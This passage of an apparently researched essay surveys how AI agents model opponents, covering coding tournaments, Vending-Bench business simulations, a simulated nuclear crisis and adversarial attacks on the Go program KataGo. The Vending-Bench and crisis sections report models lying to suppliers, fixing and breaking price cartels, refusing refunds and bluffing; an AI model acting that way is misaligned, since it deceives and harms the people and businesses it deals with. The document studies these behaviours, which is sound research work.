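The models also struggled against programs written by people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against a human expert's program. In a later test, models worked their way up a ladder of human-written programs, starting with the weakest. They played seven rounds against each program and had to win the last one to advance. The ladder for a robot game had 58 programs and the one for Core War had 264, and no model finished either. Most runs ended because a model that was often competitive lost the final round. The human programs never changed, so adapting opponents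 can't explain these failures.

### Reading the opponent's code

Yang and colleagues tested whether three models did better at Core War when they could see their opponent's code, which should help if models lose because they cannot work out what the opponent is doing. Before each revision, a model could read the program its opponent had used in the previous round. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.5. GPT-5 looked at its opponent's code in 12.8 percent of rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked in 99.3 percent.

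All three models had the same access and played only one another, so one model's gain had to be another's loss. The test can show which model benefited most from open code, but not how much knowing an opponent helps.

In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) gave only one side information about its opponent. They took strong programs from CodeClash as fixed targets and asked five models to write programs that would beat them. A model had either no information about the target, a reconstruction of its code that a language model had made by watching it play, or the real code. All five models won more often with the reconstruction than with no information, and more often still with the real code. The weaker models gained most, because strong models tended to find a winning approach over several rounds without help.

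The reconstructions came from the main part of the study, which tested prediction almost in isolation. A model watched a hidden target program play 20 games in each of five rounds and tried to write a program that would make the same moves. Rahmani and colleagues scored the result by how far its moves were from the target's, so betting 90 chips when the target bet 100 counted as nearly right. Across 75 targets, twelve models closed between 34 and 72 percent of the distance between a simple starter program and the target.

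Models could also experiment on the target by writing opponents for it to play. This reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance from 0.26 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 means identical moves and 1 means completely different ones. GPT-5 improved by only 0.01, and two weaker models barely improved on average. The design of the experiments probably explains part of the difference. In a game where snakes compete for space, GPT-5 wrote a cautious opponent that would survive long enough to put the target in many different situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often used an opponent that did nothing.

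### Time pressure and explicit opponent models

A correct prediction is of little use if it comes too late. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced STAR, a two-player war game on a map where each side sees only part of the enemy's forces. Models played one version in turns, with unlimited time to think, and another in real time. The table shows the win rates of two pairs of models, each with one version that reasons at length before acting and one that answers directly.

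| Model | Turn-based | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.23 | 0.73 |

The two versions had different sets of competitors, so it is better to compare models within a column than across a row. In both pairs, the reasoning model was ahead in the turn-based game and behind in real time. In one comparison, the direct version of Qwen3-30B-A3B took 492 actions per game and the reasoning version took 95. Li and colleagues note that the speed of the computers serving a model also matters. A real-time win rate therefore depends partly on the hosting service, and the same model could do much better on faster hardware.

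Making a model write down how its opponent decides can also change the result. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o in a game where players choose numbers from 1 to 100 and whoever comes closest to 80 percent of the average wins. After each round, the model guesses what led an opponent to its choice and adds the steps to a diagram that runs from what the opponent saw, through what it may have believed, to what it did. To predict the next choice, the model works through the diagram step by step, using its earlier correct predictions as examples.

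Against opponents that also ran on GPT-4o, prediction error fell from 43.0 to 25.3 percent and the win rate rose from 0.04 to 0.61. The two didn't improve in proportion. A diagram that only linked observations directly to actions cut the error by 12.6 percentage points and raised the win rate by 0.15. Adding the steps in between cut the error by just another 3.3 points but raised the win rate by 0.32, presumably because a small improvement in prediction can decide who wins a game where only the closest number wins.

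The finished opponent model also helped other language models. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4o's diagram and examples to LLaMA-3-8B, a much weaker model. LLaMA-3-8B's win rate against the same opponent rose from 0.07 to 0.31 without further training.

In a Minecraft contest, an explicit opponent model made almost no difference to how often a system won. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had teams of two agents compete to gather or cook food for two minutes at a time. The paper's GPT-4o system included a component that inferred the other team's tactics from its chat messages. Removing this component lowered the win rate from 46 to 45 percent. The system still adapted to particular opponents. After five matches against one team, it won 47 percent of further matches against that team and 38 percent against others.

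In the number game, a player who knows what the others will choose needs only a little arithmetic to win. In Minecraft, a team that has correctly guessed its rivals' plan still has to harvest, craft and deliver faster than they do, and Schipper and colleagues' agents were often slow or made errors in their code. An opponent model is likely to help most when poor prediction is the main limit on an agent's performance.

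### Small games and older models

These studies arguably provide little evidence about current frontier agents. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the CodeClash models from 2025, and as of December 2026 there are stronger models than even GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in RevengeBench. The test conditions also held some models back. GPT-5.4 played its live hide-and-seek matches without reasoning. The detailed tests of how it used beliefs were also small, covering just 54 decisions from six matches.

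Rahmani and colleagues measured how much such conditions can affect results. With low reasoning effort and a minimal set of tools, GPT-5.5's reconstructions were an average distance of 0.15 from their targets. With high effort and OpenAI's own coding tool, that distance fell by about half, to 0.08. The absolute scores in all these studies therefore probably understate what today's best agents can do.

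The size of the games is a weaker objection. Hide-and-seek has two actions and the opponents were short, non-deceptive programs, so inferring their beliefs should be easier than inferring a human rival's. But real opponents leave richer evidence, such as emails, prices and stated reasons, and language models may be better at interpreting those than at finding patterns in a string of As and Bs. An agent that can write code could also avoid the problem by programming the Bayesian calculation over opponent types instead of estimating the answer directly.

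A bigger gap in the evidence is that the best recent results come from tests against fixed opponents. The targets in RevengeBench never adapted, hid their strategy or reacted to experiments, as Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge. The opponents in hide-and-seek and CodeClash did adapt, and the models did worse against them, but those models were also older or had less time to reason. These studies can't show which difference explains the worse results. Finding out would require running a current model at full effort against an opponent that changes its habits once the model has learned them.

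## Does skill against opponents make an agent less trustworthy?

Training agents to predict their opponents better has a possible drawback, because an agent that can tell when others are lying also knows a good deal about how to lie. Suppose a buyer tells a supplier that another wholesaler has offered the same goods for 20 percent less. To judge the claim, the supplier has to estimate how likely an honest buyer and a liar would each be to make it. A buyer who wants to invent a quote needs the same two estimates, because a good lie has to be something an honest buyer might say. An invented discount of 20 percent, for example, is usually more believable than one of 80 percent. Opponent modelling is therefore dual-use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack.

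An agent that can deceive won't necessarily do so. A poker player who bluffs well may be honest away from the table. Whether language models become more dishonest as they get better at handling dishonest parties is an empirical question, and some of the most direct evidence comes from experiments with a simulated vending machine.

### A business among suppliers who may cheat

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with customers who demand refunds. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. Even the honest ones bargain hard, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. According to the prompt, only the agent's bank balance at the end of the year counts. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench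 Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

Trusting agents do badly in this setting. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on GPT-5.1, which paid a supplier before getting an order specification, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. GPT-5.1 also paid $2.40 per can of soda.

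Comparing two successive Anthropic models comes close to directly testing whether wariness and dishonesty go together. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of several Claude models that formed price cartels and deceived others in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by its successor, Opus 4.8, which still fixed prices but less often. However, Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

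Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 in the simulation, but it was also easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 attributes both changes to the removal of some training. Opus 4.7 had been trained on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

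This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because Anthropic changed the training on purpose and both kinds of behaviour changed. But it removed the business training and the robustness training together, so the result can't show which of them taught the model to deceive. The business training alone could have done it, since a reward for profit also rewards lying when a lie brings a better price and nothing penalises it. In that case, an agent could learn to spot cheats without learning to cheat, provided its training didn't reward cheating.

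Some of Opus 4.8's losses also had little to do with opponents. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, but still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to compress its records more often and forgot more.

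Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, though added safeguards closed the gap. This is consistent with a general loss of wariness, but Anthropic does not connect it to the removed training.

### The highest scorer did not lie

If success against other parties required dishonesty, the most successful models should be the most dishonest. The table shows average balances after a year in the single-agent version of Vending-Bench. Most details about the models' conduct come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

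| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, joined or proposed cartels in every Arena game |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
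| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices, never accepted collusion |

The models at the top and bottom of the table have the two cleanest records. GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena using clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026).

The results for the Claude models look more like a trade-off between trustworthiness and performance. Opus 4.7 used deception and did well, Opus 4.8 was honest and did badly, and Opus 5 returned to deception and set a record for the test. Opus 5.5 then stopped forming cartels and earned less. These are averages of five or six runs with wide margins of error, about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, so luck may explain part of the drop. Another Claude model, Fable 5, doesn't fit the pattern, because it went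 back to deceptive negotiation but earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's working memory at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. "Never lied" therefore means that Andon Labs found no such statement.

In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from the first supplier but not received. The new supplier matched it. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. Cuts of that size are small enough to be believable, so the model at least behaved as if it had a good estimate of what a supplier would accept.

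### Making and breaking cartels

Arena games test trust between competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Despite these proposals, Fable 5 finished behind both rivals.

In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. These counts alone are weak evidence that Fable 5 is more prone to collusion, because a gap at least this large would appear about 10 percent of the time if the two models were equally prone to it. The evidence is stronger when combined with Fable 5's emails. It sent roughly six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share that were attempts to coordinate was more than twice as high.

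It isn't always clear what should count as misconduct. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes how Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' higher prices. Competition law generally forbids agreements between sellers, not a seller's own decision to match a competitor's price, so Fable 5's refusal may have been truthful even though the private plan makes it sound two-faced.

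In July 2026, Andon Labs ran Arena games between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Inc. Russia describes how the first cartel formed and collapsed. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost the agents $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and asked for a fine or disqualification, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

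Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, so a seller can profit by cheating on such an agreement. If three sellers all charge $2.15, they make 65 cents per bottle and each serves about a third of the customers, earning about 22 cents per customer who comes by. A seller who drops to $2.14 while the others hold serves nearly everyone and earns about 64 cents. An agent that can't foresee this will lose its sales to one that can. Foreseeing it lets an agent either stay out of the cartel or cheat first, and Sol chose to cheat.

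Over the whole contest, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts are hard to compare without knowing how many agreements each model made. GPT-5.5, for example, never accepted collusion, so it had no price-fixing agreements to break. Breaking such an agreement also lowers prices for customers, so the model that broke the most agreements did not necessarily do the most harm.

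The press also disagreed about who won. Vending Times credits Opus 5 with the highest balance, $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a machine alone. TechFeed reports that Sol won the contest with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. It also notes that Anthropic had just launched Opus 5, saying it had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. That could be true even though Opus 5 lied in the contest, since a model can be honest in most settings and still lie where lying is profitable.

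Two months later, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its Arena games and rejected it every time. Its competitors, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol, were different from Opus 5's and didn't collude either, so it may have received fewer invitations than Opus 5 did. Still, it considered collusion often enough that it evidently understood what it could gain.

### Forecasts and bluffs in simulated nuclear crises

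Vending-Bench doesn't measure how well the agents predict each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded both predictions and deception. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played each other six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next action. It then chose a public signal, stating what it intended to do, and a private action, which could be different. Both sides moved at once. The models picked from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores Payne gave them, which ranged from −95 to 1,000.

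In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the rival's actual move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. On the same scale, nuclear posturing scores 175 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons starts at 450. GPT-5.2's forecasts also tended to underestimate the rival's aggression.

Claude, the best forecaster, also had the most calculated pattern of deception. At low stakes, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Once a crisis turned nuclear, it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of its mid-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones. But Gemini was the worst forecaster and also the least reliable, matching its signals only half the time. Three models are too few to establish a relationship between forecasting skill and deception, and these results don't suggest a simple one.

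The models escalated far more readily than leaders have in real crises. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached at least the given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. The other two happened after GPT-5.2 chose very aggressive moves, which were then made more extreme by a rule that occasionally escalated a player's action to represent accidents. No model ever used any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

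GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios. Without a deadline, its median peak escalation was 175, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, its median rose to 900, and GPT-5.2 won six of eight games. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one.

Rivals that had correctly learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 kept expecting it after the incentives had changed. On what became the last turn of one game, Gemini expected a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into all-out war. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for not following through. That may be right, but on that turn its signal matched the action it chose. Gemini's poor model of its opponent contributed to the surprise at least as much as any deceit by GPT-5.2.

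### Orders, simulations and missing enforcement

The bad behaviour in these tests may be due more to the tests than to the models. Vending-Bench agents are instructed to maximise profit and know that nothing else counts. According to Inc. Russia, the management in the July contest accepted complaints but never intervened. The agents also knew that they were dealing with other AIs, and many realised that they were in a simulation. They may have acted like people playing a competitive board game, whose ruthlessness doesn't usually carry over to real life.

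Some of the models' reasoning supports this explanation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to a customer, reasoning that the customers were only part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 checked whether the rules prohibited price coordination, concluded that they didn't, and went ahead. When it did turn down unethical actions, Andon Labs thought it seemed afraid of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. If Andon Labs is right about the motive, Opus 4.8's good behaviour might not last in a market where nobody punishes cheating.

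Pressure can also change what an agent does without changing its abilities. GPT-5.2 was equally skilled with and without a deadline, but the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated economy of small businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. It reports that pressure to recover losses can change which tools the agents choose, and that the options available to struggling businesses were often harmful, such as dark-web activities.

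But the instruction to maximise profit can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same goal behaved very differently. GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, and Opus 5.5 turned down the kind of cartel that Opus 5 had joined in every game. Knowing that the game was a simulation didn't always stop models from raising moral objections, either. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later pursued it in the same run on the grounds that it could pass as "market stabilization".

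Both explanations are probably partly right. A prompt that rewards only profit gives every model a reason to deceive, and differences in training affect which models do it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the instructions and the chance of punishment for one model, then repeat the test with a model trained to resist cheaters but never rewarded for cheating.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that the artificial setting is no reason to dismiss the results. People can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can. An agent that mistakes a real company's accounts for a simulation could damage the company with tactics that would be harmless in one.

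### Too much trust and too much suspicion

An agent can avoid every scam by refusing every deal, so wariness has a cost of its own. Suppose an agent can pay $300 in advance for goods that it will sell for $450. If the supplier is honest, the agent gains $150, and if not, it loses $300. If the supplier is honest with probability h, the agent gains on average by ordering when

150h > 300(1 − h),

which means that h must be above two thirds.

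Suppose one agent thinks that 90 percent of suppliers are honest when only half are. It places every order and loses an average of $75 per order. Another agent thinks that half are honest when 90 percent are. It refuses every order and gives up an average of $105 per order. In this example the suspicious agent makes the costlier mistake and is also less likely to discover it, because it never buys anything and so never sees whether the suppliers would have delivered. The trusting agent can learn from shipments that don't arrive.

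A small trial order provides some evidence at little risk, but a patient cheat can deliver several small orders honestly and then disappear with the payment for a large one. Claude's signals in the nuclear crises were similarly reliable when little was at stake and misleading when the stakes were high. Better terms can protect the agent more than a better opponent model. If the agent pays on delivery and risks only $30 in wasted costs, it gains on average by ordering from any supplier who is honest more than one time in six.

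Suspicion can also create conflict between parties who would rather cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players will cooperate indefinitely, but if one defects by accident, they then take turns retaliating. With the payoffs Foerster and colleagues used, each then loses an average of 1.5 per round, compared with 1 under continued cooperation. A second accident can leave both defecting for good. A more forgiving player would end the cycle sooner, but would also let a dishonest opponent pass off deliberate defections as accidents.

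Payne's accident rule created the same difficulty. Only the player who suffered an accident knew that it was one. The rival saw only a more aggressive move than expected and could not have told a truthful explanation from a bluff.

Unconditional cooperation doesn't solve the problem either. Payne describes an earlier prisoner's dilemma tournament in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did catastrophically in hostile environments, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents.

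The tests described here are better at revealing gullibility than excessive suspicion. When Opus 4.8 pays a fraudulent wholesaler, the payment appears in its accounts, so Andon Labs can add up all such payments. If an agent turns away an honest supplier, the lost profit lowers its final balance, but no record shows why. To detect that mistake, testers would need to include offers that look odd but are known to be fair, and count how many the agent refuses.

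## How can a superhuman player lose to a weak opponent?

An agent can beat almost every opponent and still lose to a much weaker player who exploits a specific flaw. The best-documented case is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even though a human novice could beat that opponent.

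### Robots that win by falling over

KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself. This self-play corrects a mistake only if the opposing copy exploits it, and that copy usually has the same weaknesses. Some idealised versions of self-play provably approach an equilibrium, but self-play in practice has no such guarantee.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for flaws left by self-play. They took simulated robots that other researchers had trained for two-player contests, such as one in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. They froze the runner, so that it could no longer learn, and trained a new blocker only to beat it. The resulting strategy is called an adversarial policy. It beats one system and is often weak against other opponents. Finding one is an ordinary learning problem with a single learner, because the frozen opponent doesn't adapt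 to the attacker.

An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of its games against the runner, while the adversarial blocker won 86 percent without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which could easily have won, made bad moves in response. To test whether seeing the blocker caused these mistakes, Gleave and colleagues hid its position from the runner. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78 percent of games, but beat the adversarial one 99 percent of the time. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1 percent of games, so odd behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the runner.

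These robots were not especially skilled, so better training might have removed their flaws. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as a much harder target.

### How the attack on KataGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control the most territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it looks ahead from the most promising moves before choosing one. Programmers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

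In the threat model, the attacker could run a copy of KataGo and see the network's output for any position, but not the numbers inside the network. The adversary started with no knowledge of Go and trained on about a million games against KataGo, which did not learn from these games. KataGo's own training had taken 57 million games. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever it won often enough.

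The adversary also had an unusually good model of its opponent. When an ordinary Go program looks ahead, it assumes that its opponent chooses moves as it does. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. These predictions were exact only when KataGo played without search, and the adversary lost some games because of wrong predictions. A Go expert on the team studied ten of the adversary's losses. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the decisive group immediately or on its next turn, and in some of these it delayed because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend.

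The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, and this adversary got KataGo to pass when KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on, with the settings for human-style play switched off. They were replying to people who suspected that KataGo was just following the human custom of agreeing to remove hopeless stones before counting.

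The researchers then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, and trained another adversary against the corrected program. This adversary exploited a different weakness, involving a ring of stones. The table shows how the ring adversary did against KataGo without the correction.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the ring adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
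| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but it is not a practical defence, because a single move at 10 million visits takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attack also took fairly little computing, at most 14 percent of what went into KataGo. A version of the adversary that had used only 7.6 percent already won 94 percent of games against the corrected program at 4,096 visits.

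### A ring of stones

The ring adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed loop. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary surrounds the loop from the outside, fills the empty points beside it and captures the whole loop, which is big enough to decide the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played Go for only a few months might find the moves that save the loop.

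The ring itself seems to cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed only in the colour of one or two stones. The change broke the ring but made almost no difference to the game, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. A KataGo developer, commenting on the forum post *Beyond the Board*, explains that rings are rare in self-play, so the network has little data on them, and that what it learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over well enough to make up for this.

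Apart from this trick, the adversary plays badly. Wang and colleagues ran it for a month on a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. The test was slightly unfair to the adversary because its search modeled human opponents as KataGo, though Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

People can also use the adversary's strategy. After studying its games, the team's Go expert played without help from a program and won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest bot then available on the same server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

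### Three attempts to fix the flaw

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new adversaries against each defended program, and the table shows how often the most successful adversaries won when the program used 65,536 visits. Adversaries generally won more often when the defender searched less.

| Defence | Won by a new adversary |
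|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different network architecture | 78% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 percent of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which the ring trap was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original ring adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further, using 8 percent of the computing that the defended program had needed. It still built rings, but with a slightly different shape, and its win rate against the defended program rose from 0 to 92 percent.

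Another adversary found a new flaw, which it exploits with the "gift attack". KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it could normally capture one back. Here, the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules of Go forbid. The attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search. KataGo's developer guesses that the network has learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters.

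Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries most of the time, but lost 42 percent of its games to the last one. They also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate defenders. Using less than 5 percent of the defender's computing, it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. The original ring adversary had done far better against deeper search, so the nine rounds did make KataGo harder to attack.

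The third defence tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks. Most strong Go programs use these networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore fail to recognise a ring as a whole. Tseng and colleagues built a program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. The original ring adversary had not trained against this program but still won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play.

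A more recent design looks better, but it has had an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They played 30 games against the original adversary from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. A purely convolutional network lost 70 percent of these games, and the mixed network lost 24 percent. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. All three of Tseng and colleagues' defended programs did well against the original adversary and much worse against one trained against them, so 24 percent is probably optimistic.

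Attacking was harder than the comparisons of computing suggest. An attacker needed only 5 or 8 percent as much computing as the defender, but the defender's total includes the computing used to learn Go. In the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. KataGo needed little computing to learn to beat any adversary it had already met, but finding new adversaries for it to learn from took much more.

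### Was it a fair fight?

The attacker could consult KataGo without limit, which most real attackers can't do. A company that offers a system only over the internet can limit how often each customer uses it, and would probably notice one who played a million games. Attackers can get around this by practising on one system and attacking another. Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs. People who understood the trick did much better because they could adjust it during the game, and they have beaten several other programs with it, including FineArt, whose code is not public. Practising on a different system works only if it shares a flaw with the target, as Go programs with similar training apparently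 do.

KataGo also could not learn between games. A professional who lost to the ring trap would study the game afterwards and probably not fall for it again, but KataGo kept playing the same way however many games it lost. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption that the victim does not learn on the grounds that developers of safety-critical systems normally check a system and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. This assumption is realistic between updates. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating during an attack, but they did not test any. Such a defence might stop the ring trap after a few losses, though an attacker could also try to teach it something false.

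The comparison with humans is also uneven, because nobody can play a million games against a copy of a professional that forgets each game. An attacker who could might find weaknesses in professionals too, though probably subtler ones than a trap that a beginner can see.

The hardest objection to settle is that Go may not resemble other tasks. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A single misjudged group can lose the game, and nobody steps in to correct the mistake, whereas a company can have a person check an agent's large payments. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because the programs are so far ahead of humans, each turn offers a limited set of moves, and the programs already train by playing against an opponent. Both arguments have some force. The Go results show that a program can be superhuman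 on average and still make gross errors against a particular opponent, but they don't show how common such errors are in systems that do other work.

The training method may matter more than the task. The poker program Libratus used an algorithm designed to approach an equilibrium, and Wang and colleagues list such algorithms among the possible remedies for Go. The original algorithm is hard to apply to games as large as Go, but related methods have worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and even more possible games.

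### One number cannot describe a cycle

Go players, chess players and AI developers often summarise strength with an Elo rating. The system gives each player a number R and predicts that player A will beat player B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should win about 76 percent of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so the Elo system implies that results are transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C.

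Suppose instead that A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half its games, so Elo gives all three the same rating. It then predicts that each player has a 50 percent chance of winning any match, although every result is certain.

The ring adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and novices beat the ring adversary. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, which would make such cycles rare among strong players. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits would be rated about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. A 97 percent win rate against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points higher still. Elo would therefore predict that the adversary beats the world's best player in about 999 games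 out of 1,000.

Ratings also depend on which opponents are in the pool. To the example of A, B and C, we can add a twin of C who plays exactly as C does, so that the two each win half of their games against each other. B then always beats two opponents, while A always loses to two. If everyone plays everyone else equally often, Elo puts B about 183 points above A and predicts that B will win 74 percent of its games against A, although A wins all of them. B moves from joint first to first without any player changing, because the pool contains another player that B can beat.

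KataGo's project site rates the program's successive networks from about two million games, all between KataGo networks. The site mixes different networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but says that using only KataGo networks may inflate the ratings slightly. The ratings are useful for comparing the networks in ordinary play, but no opponent in the pool deliberately sets ring traps, so the strong new networks added in March and April 2026 could rate highly whether or not they still misjudge rings. Rankings in CodeClash, the programming tournament for language models, also depend on the choice of opponents.

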